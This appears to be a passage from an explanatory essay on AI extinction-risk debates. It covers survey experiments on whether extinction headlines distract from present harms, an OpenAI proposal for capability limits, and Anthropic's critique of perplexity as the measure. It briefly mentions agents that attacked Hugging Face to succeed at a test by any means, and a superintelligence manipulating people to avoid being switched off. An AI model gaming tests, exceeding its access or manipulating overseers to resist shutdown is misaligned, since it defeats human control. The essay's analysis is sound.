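The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table gives their effect on ratings of *present* harms, compared with the control group. If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, these numbers should be negative. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

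| Experiment | What people rated about present harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (3,000 people) | AI's capability of causing them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| 2 (3,000 people) | Their impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2 | Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 (4,800 people) | AI's capability of causing them | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | AI's capability of causing them | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
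| 3 | Their impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that is clearly not due to chance. The seventh, the impact rating in the second experiment, fell by almost half a point and only just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. That drop hints at distraction, but it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. The third experiment wasn't an exact repeat, though, because its participants rated all the statements about each type of outcome, while those in the second rated one randomly chosen statement of each type. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

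So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or misinformation. But the experiments measured what people said a few minutes after reading five headlines. They didn't measure the effect of years of coverage, or where governments, foundations and newspapers put their money and staff. Voters might keep worrying about biased software while officials spent the budget on superintelligence. The examples in Swoboda and colleagues are better evidence for that version of the charge, but they are only examples.

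The same paper examines an argument related to the distraction argument. On this view, AI could destroy humanity only through human recklessness or malice, which we have good reason to curb anyway, so nobody needs to study extinction separately. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study the worst cases to learn which kinds of recklessness matter most.

Extinction may also not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages and concluded that warnings about extinction had not led to sustained public action, and that people became more concerned when they heard about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. If companies chose extinction to distract the public, it was a poor choice, although Coxon's post shows that the subject can still draw an enormous audience for a few weeks.

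### The limits that OpenAI proposed

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on a limit to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limit would rise over time, but a company could pass it only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. They said they would rather go without superintelligence than give up human control.

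All the same suspicions and replies apply to this proposal. It is flattering to OpenAI because it implies that the company will soon have AI far beyond human ability that it could hold back, but investors can also infer from it that there is a ceiling on what they are paying for. It would restrain the leading companies first, because those below the limit could keep catching up. Later it might protect the leaders, if newcomers had to meet an expensive standard that the leaders had written. A voluntary agreement could also persuade lawmakers that they needn't act. Brockman was another early backer of Leading the Future, which gives some reason to suspect that aim.

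The choice of measure matters as much as the motive. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and improving that probability to one in two lowers its perplexity to 2.

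Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. This last point is serious because reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to succeed at a test by any means they could find. A rival would have reason to object to OpenAI's choice of measure whatever its merits. But companies don't usually give competitors figures like these, so publishing them is stronger evidence of good faith than the criticism is of bad faith.

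The idea of limits resembles another argument Swoboda and colleagues examine, that humanity will pass several checkpoints on the way to disaster and can stop at any of them. They doubt the checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence, because it could manipulate the people who are supposed to switch it off. The proposed limits would apply earlier, while stopping is still possible, but they depend on a measurement that the two companies haven't agreed on. If the companies agree, outsiders will be able to see whether one that reaches the limit stops. Stopping would cost it a great deal of money, so it would reveal more about the company's motives than any warning has.
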